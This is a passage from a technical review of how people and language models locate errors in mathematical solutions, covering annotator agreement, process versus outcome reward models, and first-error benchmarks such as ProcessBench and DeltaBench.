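This calculation treats missed errors and false alarms alike, but the project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from errors one judge had overlooked. In the extreme case where judges never reject a sound proof, the same agreement rate would mean that each judge misses about 8% of flawed proofs, given that 57% of the proofs in the corpus were judged incorrect.

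The true rate could be higher still, because two judges who miss the same error count as agreeing. The judges could also abstain from proofs they found too convoluted, and for much of the project they saw a list of possible issues written by the model o4-mini. Dekoninck and colleagues found no sign that these lists biased the judges towards o4-mini's verdicts, but two judges with the same list could still miss the same unlisted error.

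Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, collected human labels to test an automatic grader for university-level problems. Two qualified annotators independently read 180 solutions, each with a reference solution beside it. They gave a verdict on each solution and identified the first substantive error in any they rejected. They agreed on the verdict for 89.4% of solutions, almost the same rate as in the Open Proof Corpus. But when both rejected a solution, they named the same step in only 52.8% of cases (95% confidence interval 43% to 62%).

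The percentages are consistent with both annotators rejecting 108 of the 180 solutions and naming the same step in 57 of those. If so, they gave the same verdict, and the same step when they rejected a solution, on about 61% of the 180.

When both annotators rejected a solution, the steps they marked were identical or adjacent in 76.9% of cases. So in about half of the disagreements over location, the steps were adjacent. Fang and colleagues divided solutions at blank lines unless they already had numbered steps, and an error that spans two paragraphs has no single correct location. In the remaining 23% of cases, the steps were at least two apart, and the annotators were probably objecting to different things.

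Outside mathematics, Recchia and colleagues had experts in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban read arguments by language models and flag any sentence that was illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. For surgery and Lojban, two reviewers read each sentence. They agreed on 80% of the surgical sentences and 84% of the Lojban ones, but much of that agreement was on sentences that neither reviewer flagged. Of the sentences that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged 56% in surgery and 78% in Lojban. Agreement may have been higher for Lojban because the questions were about grammar and had firmer rules. An average surgical argument had 11 sentences, and the reviewers disagreed on about two of them.

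| Source | What people had to agree on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Verdict on a whole proof | 90.4% |
| Fang and colleagues | Verdict on a whole solution | 89.4% |
| Fang and colleagues | First error, when both reject | 52.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, flawed Omni-MATH solutions | First error, among three people, discards excluded | 47.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues, surgery | Whether a given sentence has a serious problem | 80% |
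| Recchia and colleagues, surgery | The same, for sentences that anyone flagged | 56% |

Two people can agree on a verdict but disagree about the reason for it. In Fang and colleagues' data, the labellers blamed different steps in nearly half of the solutions they both rejected. The agreement rates don't show which task is harder, because two people who guess verdicts at random agree about half the time, while two people who guess among nine steps agree about a ninth of the time.

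### Which error counts

Some of the disagreement over location may be about how much an error matters. Models often make minor slips before the mistake that ruins a proof. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled more than the first error in *AdvancedMathBench*. Their experts read the whole proof and looked for the first fatal error, which invalidates the whole argument. They also marked any recoverable errors before it, which are local faults that a small correction would fix. The experts could see several models' attempts at the same check but were told not to trust them by default.

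One example is a proof that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 defines the normal vector under one sign convention and then applies a curvature formula that assumes the other. Step 9 concludes that the circle is shortest because any shortest curve would have to be a circle, but it doesn't prove that a shortest curve exists. The experts marked step 9 as fatal and step 5 as recoverable. An annotator asked to name "the first error" could defend either answer. One who stopped at step 5 would reject the proof for a trivial reason and miss the serious error in step 9.

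The treatment of small errors also affects the verdict on the whole proof, so two readers could notice the same faults in this one and reach opposite verdicts. If the sign slip in step 5 were the only fault, Kong and colleagues would still label the proof incorrect, because they reserve "correct" for proofs with no errors, even recoverable ones. Fang and colleagues' annotators had to accept solutions whose only defects were in notation or presentation, so they might well have passed it.

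Graders can still disagree when they award points instead of making an all-or-nothing choice. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts scored proofs against a marking scheme for each problem, and two of them independently graded more than 40% of the solutions. Small differences arose over partly correct proofs. The experts flagged a disagreement only when their scores differed by more than one point, and settled it by discussion.

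Disagreement this large makes a first-error score hard to interpret when the labels come from one person. If one of Fang and colleagues' annotators had supplied the answer key, the other would have scored only 53% on locating errors in the solutions that both rejected. A model with the same score could be as good as a human expert. Benchmark designers therefore require annotators to agree before accepting a label. Zheng and colleagues used voting and discarded cases without enough agreement. Pandit and colleagues added three rounds of review to an initial grading that took an average of 90 minutes per response.

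## Reward models trained on step labels and on whole-solution labels

A process reward model (PRM), such as the one Lightman and colleagues trained on PRM800K, learns from step labels. The older alternative is an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns from one label per solution, usually whether the final answer is right. Several groups have compared the two kinds, but most of them measure how often a reward model picks a solution with the right answer, which is only indirect evidence about which kind finds more errors.

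### Training the models and choosing among N solutions

To train their ORM, Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write 100 solutions to each problem and checked the final answers automatically. The ORM learned to predict, at every word or word fragment, whether the solution's final answer was correct, and its last prediction is the solution's score. An ORM therefore reads the steps, but its training labels don't indicate where a wrong solution went wrong. The PRM learned to predict the human label after each step, and the researchers multiplied its step scores to score the whole solution.

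Researchers usually test reward models with best-of-N selection. A language model generates N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the researchers check the highest-scoring solution's final answer. The standard baseline is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer without using a reward model.

Judging reward models by the answers they select does not measure how well they find errors, since a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step counts as a success. The scores also matter only for ranking solutions. Suppose a reward model gives every sound solution a score of 0.4 and every flawed one 0.3. It would select perfectly, but using it to reject solutions that score below 0.5 would reject them all.

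The test also leaves little room for reward models to differ, since their choice only matters on problems where some candidate solutions are right and others wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, generated eight solutions per problem on seven problem sets. Majority voting got 66.2% right on average, and a perfect selector would have got 74.7%, so no reward model could beat voting by more than 8.5 points.

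### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison in 2022, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They generated 96 solutions per problem and weighted a vote among the final answers by the reward model's scores. They selected the highest-scoring solution that gave the winning answer. For each system, human raters checked the reasoning in 200 solutions with correct final answers.

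| How the solver learned | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right-answer solutions with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| From its own right-answer solutions | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |

With the same solver, the outcome reward model (ORM) and the process reward model (PRM) gave almost the same results. Out of 200 solutions, about nine had reasoning errors with the ORM and about seven with the PRM, a gap smaller than the disagreement between raters. When an error counted only if both raters marked it, the rate was 0.6% for the ORM and 0.5% for the PRM. When one rater was enough, the rates were 8.3% and 6.5%.

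The large difference in reasoning errors is between two solvers that both used an ORM to select solutions. The solver trained on human-written solutions had a reasoning error rate of 4.4%, compared with 12.4% for the solver trained on its own attempts that reached the right answer. The paper's evidence that process supervision reduces reasoning errors is therefore mostly about training the solver, and gives little information about the choice of evaluator.

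Uesato and colleagues had human step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they started the PRM from the trained ORM and adjusted it with those labels. The ORM already behaved much like a step checker, as its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer itself. They warn that this result may not hold in subjects where wrong reasoning often leads to right answers.

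### Competition problems and recent exams

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels, and found that the PRM was clearly better. The table shows the share of problems for which each method selected a correct answer from 1,860 solutions per problem on MATH and 100 on the exams. AP exams are American tests of introductory university material, and AMC 10 and 12 are school mathematics competitions.

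| Test | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All four exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The exams were newer than the models' training data, so the models can't have memorised the questions. The PRM did best on every exam. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead over voting comes entirely from the AMC problems.

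On MATH, the PRM's advantage grew with the number of candidates. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's choices got slightly worse as candidates were added, but the PRM's did not. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the reward model overrates, and best-of-N selection will pick that solution if it gets the top score. The PRM seems to have overrated fewer wrong solutions, at least on easy problems.

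However, the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger than the PRM's and shared no solutions with it. The PRM trained mostly on convincing wrong solutions. The ORM's labels also marked solutions as correct if they reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, so some of its training taught it to accept errors.

Lightman and colleagues removed these differences in a smaller experiment. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels, which they generated automatically. One group of models learned from the large PRM's step labels, up to the first error. Another learned only whether the large PRM had accepted every step, and a third learned only whether the final answer was right. The researchers repeated this with 1 to 200 training solutions per problem and tested each model by having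 it choose among 500 candidate solutions.

The models trained on step labels did best at every size of training set. Models trained on the large PRM's overall verdicts did noticeably better than those trained on final-answer labels, which shows that it hurts training to accept correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. The gap between step labels and overall verdicts is the cleanest evidence in the paper, because both kinds of label mark the same solutions as flawed and the step labels add only the location of the first error.

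Lightman and colleagues explain the benefit as easier credit assignment. If a twenty-step solution is labelled only as wrong, the reward model has to infer which step is wrong. On hard problems, where most solutions are wrong, another such label adds little information. They attribute Uesato and colleagues' different result to the scale of the supervision, since in their own experiment a little step supervision worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

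The smaller experiment took its step labels from another PRM, and these may be easier for a small model to imitate than human judgements. Its results support the claim that step labels make better training data in mathematics. But it still tested only whether the selected answer was right, not how many errors either kind of reward model would catch.

### Step labels estimated from continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them instead. To label a step, they give a language model the problem and the solution up to that step, and have it finish the solution several times. If K continuations produce c right answers, there are two common ways to turn the result into a label, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) sets out:

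soft label = c / K

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation. The only data it needs is problems with known answers, but it takes a great deal of computation. OmegaPRM, a method described in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), reduces the computation by using binary search to find the first error. It tests a step in the middle of the solution, then searches the earlier or later half depending on the result, so a sixteen-step solution needs about four tests instead of sixteen.

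These labels measure the chance that this particular model will reach the right answer from a given step, which isn't the same as whether the step is correct. Suppose a model makes a false step in an easy problem but notices and repairs it in 30% of continuations. With eight continuations, the false step gets a hard label of "correct" 94% of the time. If a correct first step in a very hard problem leads to the right answer in only 5% of continuations, it gets labelled "incorrect" 66% of the time, again with eight continuations.

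Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model as a process reward model (PRM) on different sources of step labels. They tested the resulting PRMs on best-of-8 selection and on the first-error task of *ProcessBench*.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Right answers selected | Balanced F1 on first errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd, a public dataset) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9% |
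| Continuations (Zhang and colleagues' own) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| A language model's judgement of each step | The same 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5% |

The PRM trained on the most estimated labels was the best at selecting answers, but much less accurate than the one trained on human labels at finding errors. The differences in selection are small, and none of the four PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%, so their order probably means little. The differences in finding errors are much larger, so someone choosing among these PRMs by best-of-8 results alone could easily have picked one that was much worse at checking reasoning.

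Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step explain part of this. One continuation from the wrong step has already reached the right answer, so others probably will too, and the step will look correct. On the *ProcessBench* solutions of this kind, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd located the error in an average of 3.8% across the four problem sets, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels. Best-of-N selection doesn't penalise these misses, because the answers are right.

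Zhang and colleagues also found signs that some PRMs score solutions mainly by the final answer. Four public PRMs gave the last step, which usually states the answer, the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Under the product or minimum rule, that score largely determines the solution's rank.

Estimated labels also need a different way of combining scores. If each score is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. A ten-step solution with an even chance of success at every step would get a product of about 0.001. The last score already covers the whole solution, and Zhang and colleagues found that it worked better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on estimated labels. They found the opposite for PRMs trained on judgements by people or language models.

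They addressed this by keeping only the solutions for which the continuations and a language model's judgement both placed the error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it performed as well as one trained on the language model's judgements of the full set. *SCAN* (2025) instead tries to make training robust to noise in the estimated labels.

Zhang and colleagues used their filtering method to train a 72-billion-parameter PRM, which they compared with an ORM of the same size. The two were almost equal at best-of-8 selection (69.3% for the PRM and 68.9% for the ORM), but at finding the first error, the PRM had a balanced F1 of 78.3% and the ORM only 38.9%. This is the clearest case of two reward models that select about equally well but differ greatly in finding errors. The first-error comparison is somewhat unfair to the ORM, though, because the researchers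 had to feed it unfinished solutions, one step longer each time, to get a score for each step.

### Results outside mathematics

PRMs have not always been better than ORMs at selecting answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared four kinds of reward model that started from the same base models. Two were a standard ORM and a standard PRM, which output scores directly. The other two, a generative ORM and a generative PRM, write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. The generative ORM gives one verdict on the whole solution, while the generative PRM gives a verdict on each step and stops at the first one it marks as wrong.

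On mathematics, the ordinary PRM beat the ordinary ORM, as in Lightman and colleagues' work, but the generative ORM slightly outperformed the generative PRM. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, health and history. There the ordinary ORM did about as well as the ordinary PRM, the generative PRM did worst, and the generative ORM did best overall.

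The generative ORM may succeed partly by checking steps, since it writes out its check and can go through the solution line by line before giving a single verdict. The accuracy of ORMs also depends on the intermediate steps. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps of some solutions with steps from other solutions but kept the final steps unchanged, both kinds of ORM became much less accurate.

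Lee and colleagues attribute the PRMs' results partly to solution length. A longer solution gives a PRM more chances to reject a sound step, as in the arithmetic for derived verdicts. They prove that a PRM's expected squared error, on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed limit. The PRM result assumes that each step adds some error on average and that errors at different steps aren't too strongly correlated. The ORM result depends on an assumption about how much the ORM's error varies, so it doesn't establish that long solutions are as easy to judge as short ones.

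Their measurements only partly fit this account. Both PRMs lost more accuracy than the ORMs as solutions got longer. But across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and improvement over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM and only −0.06 for the ordinary one. If each of the 14 subjects is one data point, a correlation weaker than about 0.53 could easily be due to chance. So length may explain the generative PRM's trouble, but it doesn't explain why the ordinary PRM lost its lead.

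Another part of the explanation is that PRMs reject solutions that recover from a mistake. Lee and colleagues tested PRMs on the 15.3% of *ProcessBench* solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer, and the PRMs did particularly badly. Their test counts accepting these solutions as correct, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted a PRM as failing on the same solutions if it did not find the error. A PRM that rejects them judges the reasoning well despite being wrong about the answer. Rejection would be too harsh for any solutions that contain a later correction, as some may, but others reach the right answer by luck.

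The step labels for mathematics came from humans (PRM800K), but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote those for the other subjects. Both the subject and the source of labels changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels, the ordinary PRM's accuracy fell sharply, so label noise is a plausible reason for its weaker results outside mathematics.

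The generative PRM was less sensitive to flipped labels, but its training data included far fewer long solutions than the test did. The researchers kept a written check for training only if its verdicts matched the known labels. A check of a long solution has to match on many steps, so this filter removed most of the long examples. Relaxing the filter kept more examples but didn't improve the results.

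*ContextPRM (2025)* reports that PRMs can improve selection outside mathematics if they learn to judge whether each step follows coherently from the context, rather than whether it is correct in isolation. This suggests that the weakness Lee and colleagues found comes at least partly from how people have trained PRMs. The results from Lee and colleagues are still a good reason not to assume step labels help in every subject, especially when a model wrote the labels.

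### Whether step labels are necessary in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether learning from outcomes must take much more data than learning from steps. In their model, every step earns a reward, and the learner sees only the total for each complete solution. The learner looks for a step-reward function whose totals best fit the data, by least squares. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in predicting a solver's average total reward is at most a constant times

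H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions in the data, and |R| is the number of reward functions considered. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all steps and situations, of the new solver's probability of taking a step to that of the solver that produced the data. If C is moderate, the amount of data needed grows polynomially with H rather than exponentially. Jia and colleagues therefore argue that any practical advantage of step supervision probably comes from the training algorithms rather than from a basic lack of information in outcome labels.

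The theorem assumes that the data come from one fixed solver, that the true reward function is among those considered, and that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. The coverage condition is the hardest to meet for written reasoning. The result is powerful when many solutions pass through the same situation, as many routes through a maze pass through the same junction. For a language model, however, the situation usually includes all the text so far, so two solutions hardly ever share one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C is then essentially the coverage of entire solutions, which can grow exponentially with length.

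Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem limits the error in a solver's average reward but not the error in judging a single step. Adding 0.2 to the reward of every first step and subtracting 0.2 from every second step changes how the steps are judged but leaves every total the same, so both reward functions fit the data equally well. A learner could therefore predict totals very well and still identify the wrong step as the mistake.

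Jia and colleagues also construct a case in which rewarding each step by the expected total reward after it, which soft labels estimate from continuations, trains a solver that falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward. Rewarding the step's advantage, meaning how much it raises the expected total above the average for that point, avoids this problem. But advantage doesn't measure correctness either. A false step that the solver always recovers from can have an advantage of zero, the same as a true step that makes no progress.

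## Tests that ask language models to find the first error

First-error tests such as ProcessBench ask a model for the earliest incorrect step in a solution, if there is one. They directly measure whether the model can find a particular mistake, which choosing the best of several solutions doesn't show. Zheng and colleagues score the answers by balanced F1, and on a flawed solution a model earns credit only if it identifies the exact first incorrect step. Finding that step is harder than noticing that something is wrong. For example, comparing signs is enough to reject the cosine solution, but not to find the false identity.

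Two earlier benchmarks, MR-GSM8K (on grade-school problems) and MR-Ben (on a wider range of subjects), also had models mark solutions instead of writing them. MR-Ben's full task includes explaining and correcting the error, although *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses only the part that involves locating the error. Requiring an explanation guards against lucky guesses, and the explanation can also be useful. In a *Reasoning Jury* experiment, a model retried 877 competition solutions in which a panel of models had flagged defects. It got 71.2% right when it saw only the locations of the defects, and 76.2% when it also saw what was wrong and how serious it was.

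### ProcessBench scores in 2024

Zheng and colleagues tested PRMs and also general language models prompted to critique each solution. The table gives balanced F1 for some of them.

| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2% | 88.9% | 87.2% | 82.4% | 87.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0% | 78.7% | 57.8% | 61.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 53.5% | 61.9% |
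| PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2% | 62.6% | 50.7% | 44.3% | 56.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8% | 53.6% | 22.9% | 21.0% | 42.1% |

The best general model was o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Zheng and colleagues trained the best PRM themselves, on the human labels in PRM800K, and it beat every public PRM they tested. They think prompted models have an advantage because they can reason at length before judging a step, whereas these PRMs score it immediately.

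Every evaluator in the table did worse on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones. The drop was largest for Skywork-PRM-7B, which turns scores into verdicts using a threshold that Zheng and colleagues chose on GSM8K. But the threshold accounted for only a small part of the drop, since choosing the best one for Omni-MATH raised the model's score there from 21.0% to just 23.1%.

The comparison between QwQ-32B-Preview and GPT-4o is uneven because the open models' scores come from a majority vote over eight answers, while GPT-4o and o1-mini answered once. With a single answer, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged only 49.1%, well below GPT-4o. For that single answer, the model always picked the most likely next word, which it did not do for the vote, so voting may not explain the whole difference between its two scores.

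### Accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions

Two models can have the same balanced F1 even if one misses more errors and the other raises more false alarms. The next table separates these two kinds of mistakes for the easiest problem set and one of the hardest.

| Evaluator | GSM8K: flawed | GSM8K: sound | Omni-MATH: flawed | Omni-MATH: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 97.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% |
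| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5% | 96.9% | 28.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 49.8% | 96.9% | 19.0% | 96.3% |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.4% | 6.2% | 32.0% | 0.8% |

Most of these evaluators accept sound solutions far more reliably than they locate errors. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found the same pattern on ProcessBench. As the problems get harder, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct locates fewer errors but wrongly rejects hardly any more sound solutions. GPT-4o gets worse in both respects, and wrongly rejects about a third of the sound Omni-MATH solutions.

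Longer solutions explain only a little of GPT-4o's decline. Sound solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 7.4 on Omni-MATH. If GPT-4o's false alarms were independent and equally frequent per step on both, the extra length would lower the share of sound solutions it accepts from 91% to about 87%. GPT-4o actually accepts 66% on Omni-MATH, so it must also misjudge individual steps more often there.

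A first-error test needs to include correct solutions as well as flawed ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reports an error in nearly every solution, but it locates more of the errors in the Omni-MATH solutions than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A test with only flawed solutions would therefore rank the smaller model above the larger one.

### Whether ProcessBench still separates models

PRMs have improved a lot since 2024. The 72-billion-parameter PRM described in the last section reached 78.3% in 2025. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM that writes out an analysis of each step and reached 75.8%. It scored about as well on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH (75.3%) as on the grade-school problems in GSM8K (74.7%), so PRMs don't necessarily do worse on olympiad problems. It located a smaller share of the errors in the GSM8K solutions than in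 the Omni-MATH solutions.

The benchmark is therefore still useful for comparing PRMs. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly, while one trained with large-scale step supervision scored highest overall. But none of the PRMs above matched the 87.9% that o1-mini scored in 2024.

It's less clear how well ProcessBench separates the strongest general models. The GPRM comparison includes no general model released after 2024, and o1-mini's score was only about 12 points below the maximum. Some of the remaining misses may be labelling errors, which Zheng and colleagues consider more likely on olympiad problems. *Reasoning Jury* excludes ProcessBench because its solutions are much shorter than those in newer benchmarks. It reports that GPT-5.4 scored ten points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (83.9% compared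 with 73.7%) on the step labels of one newer benchmark, *Hard2Verify*.

Some newer models still have trouble with ProcessBench's easiest problems, which come from GSM8K. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model, located 80.7% of the errors in the GSM8K solutions and accepted 79.3% of the error-free ones when it judged each solution in a single pass. Its balanced F1 was 80%, compared with 93.2% for o1-mini.

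### Errors in long chains of thought

ProcessBench solutions usually have fewer than ten steps. Reasoning models write far longer chains of thought, in which they try approaches, abandon them and sometimes correct themselves. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a benchmark built from 1,236 such chains by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The chains cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, and average about 4,400 tokens (words or word fragments).

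Labelling every line would have been slow, so He and colleagues had GPT-4 group the lines into sections, each covering one subtask. A chain has 16 sections on average. Annotators with postgraduate degrees marked whether each section contained an error and, if so, where the error began. The evaluator must list every flawed section instead of just the first. This suits long chains better, because an early mistake may belong to an attempt that the model later drops.

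The score is an ordinary F1 for detecting flawed sections, calculated for each chain and then averaged. The best model, GPT-4-turbo-128k, scored 40.8%. It found 57.2% of the flawed sections, but only 37.4% of the sections it flagged were flawed.

The models ranked very differently on DeltaBench than on ProcessBench, where o1-mini was far ahead of GPT-4o. On DeltaBench, o1-mini scored 19.9% and GPT-4o scored 30.9%. The two benchmarks use different kinds of F1, so the drop in o1-mini's score means little, but the reversal is striking. Stopping after the first error can't fully explain o1-mini's low score, because its precision was as low as its recall (both 22.9%). These results predate the current frontier models, so they are weak evidence of how well models can now check a long chain.

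He and colleagues found that prompted models did well on chains of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens but markedly worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000. PRMs did worse overall, but their scores changed little with length. He and colleagues attribute this stability to the PRMs' scoring one section at a time. Longer chains probably also come from harder problems, so length alone may not explain the prompted models' decline.

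Most models were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising errors of strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors.

The PRMs' low F1 scores are partly due to the rule for turning their section scores into verdicts. He et al. flagged a section if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. By this rule, Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM had an F1 of only 3.1%, yet the section it scored lowest was flawed in 32% of chains. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best PRM, the figures were 29.2% and 49%. A PRM can therefore be fairly useful for choosing which section to inspect first, even if its F1 is very low under a fixed threshold.

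### What a reference solution adds

Human experts found it easier to mark solutions when they had a reference solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They used 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school problems from the VtG dataset and 2,077 wrong solutions from PRM800K.

Each model looked for the first error under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the problem and the wrong solution. In the second, it also saw a correct reference solution. In the third, it first used the reference to correct the wrong solution, keeping the original method and changing as little as possible. It then looked for the error with the corrected version available. The table gives the share of first errors located.

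| Model | VtG: alone | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected version | PRM800K: alone | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama3-70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
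| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| Random step | 18.3% | | | 9.5% | | |

The reference solution helped most models, but even with it GPT-4o missed more than a third of the errors in grade-school solutions. A reference often solves the problem differently, so its steps may not match those in the wrong solution. In one of the paper's examples, the student introduces an unknown x and takes six steps, while the reference reaches the answer directly in three. A corrected version of the student's own work is much easier to compare line by line. Providing one raised Llama3-70B's score on VtG by another 12 points but made almost no difference to GPT-4o's.

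On both datasets, Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse with the corrected version than with no help. It often left the first error in place and added contradictory steps later to make the final answer match the reference, which made the error harder to find. Srivatsa and colleagues checked a sample of corrections by hand and judged 69.6% of this model's to be correct, compared with over 93% for most of the other models.

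Across models and prompts, Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak correlation between solving a problem and locating the error in someone else's attempt. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B-Math correctly solved the step that a student had got wrong, but failed to repair it in the student's solution.

They also trained a classifier to predict which errors the models would locate. The most informative feature, with 17.9% of the total importance, was how closely the reference or corrected version matched the student's work up to the error. The error's relative position in the solution came next among the features describing the error, with 13.1%, but importance scores don't show whether early or late errors are easier to locate. The classifier also fitted its data almost perfectly, so these percentages may partly reflect chance patterns in the sample.

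The paper's title is too sweeping. Srivatsa and colleagues didn't test any model from the o1 family, and o1-mini had already located 88.9% of the errors in ProcessBench's grade-school solutions. Their test also contains no error-free solutions, so it can't show whether a reference solution reduces false alarms. It does isolate the task of locating errors well, because the models were in effect told that each solution contained one.

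### Where an error begins and where it becomes visible

Srivatsa and colleagues found that when a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the error much later than it occurred. A misreading can lead to several steps that seem reasonable in themselves before one that is obviously wrong. The models did not show this tendency with calculation errors, and they placed errors involving missing or extra variables slightly too early.

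Wang and colleagues designed a method for finding errors that only become visible in later steps. An ordinary sequential check tests whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and marks the first step that fails as the error. Their method also tests whether each step is a valid basis for the next one. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, a language model divides that step and the next into smaller pieces and checks them again. The model then considers up to five steps as possible origins of the error, rewrites each one, tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency, and chooses one as the origin.

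The check against the next step can reveal an error sooner, but it can also flag the wrong step. In the cosine solution, step 2 correctly reduces the angle to 208°, but it would fail this check because step 3 applies a false identity. Wang and colleagues recognise this ambiguity. Without the final stage, their accuracy on flawed solutions fell from 68.1% to 44.9%, below the 56.3% they got with none of the three additions.

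They prove that a check using both tests never raises its first alarm later than a purely sequential one. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because adding a test can't delay the first alarm. The proof doesn't show that the earlier alarm falls on the right step, or how often errors in real solutions first become visible at a different step from the one where they originate.

The measured gains are uneven. The table compares the proposed method with GoV, which checks blocks of reasoning in sequence. MedReason is a set of 450 medical arguments, half of which contain an inserted error.

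| Test and model | GoV: flawed | GoV: sound | Wang and colleagues: flawed | Wang and colleagues: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1% | 94.8% | 68.1% | 94.3% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% | 97.4% | 76.8% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7% | 95.3% | 80.7% | 95.3% |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-32B | 27.6% | 81.8% | 40.0% | 71.1% |
| MedReason, Llama3.3-70B | 12.4% | 88.4% | 27.1% | 86.7% |

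On grade-school mathematics, the method improves little on a sequential check. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it locates the error in only two more of the 207 flawed solutions, and with Qwen2.5-72B, it locates more errors but also raises more false alarms. The medical gains are larger, though Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on sound arguments falls by about 11 points.

The best support for the idea of delayed symptoms comes from an artificial task, adding up triangles of numbers, in which Wang and colleagues could control the depth of the reasoning. With Llama3.3-70B, their method scored slightly below GoV at depth 2 (98.4% against 99.4%) but well above it at depth 8 (56.5% against 46.6%). This pattern would be expected if errors in deeper problems can pass through more steps before they become visible.

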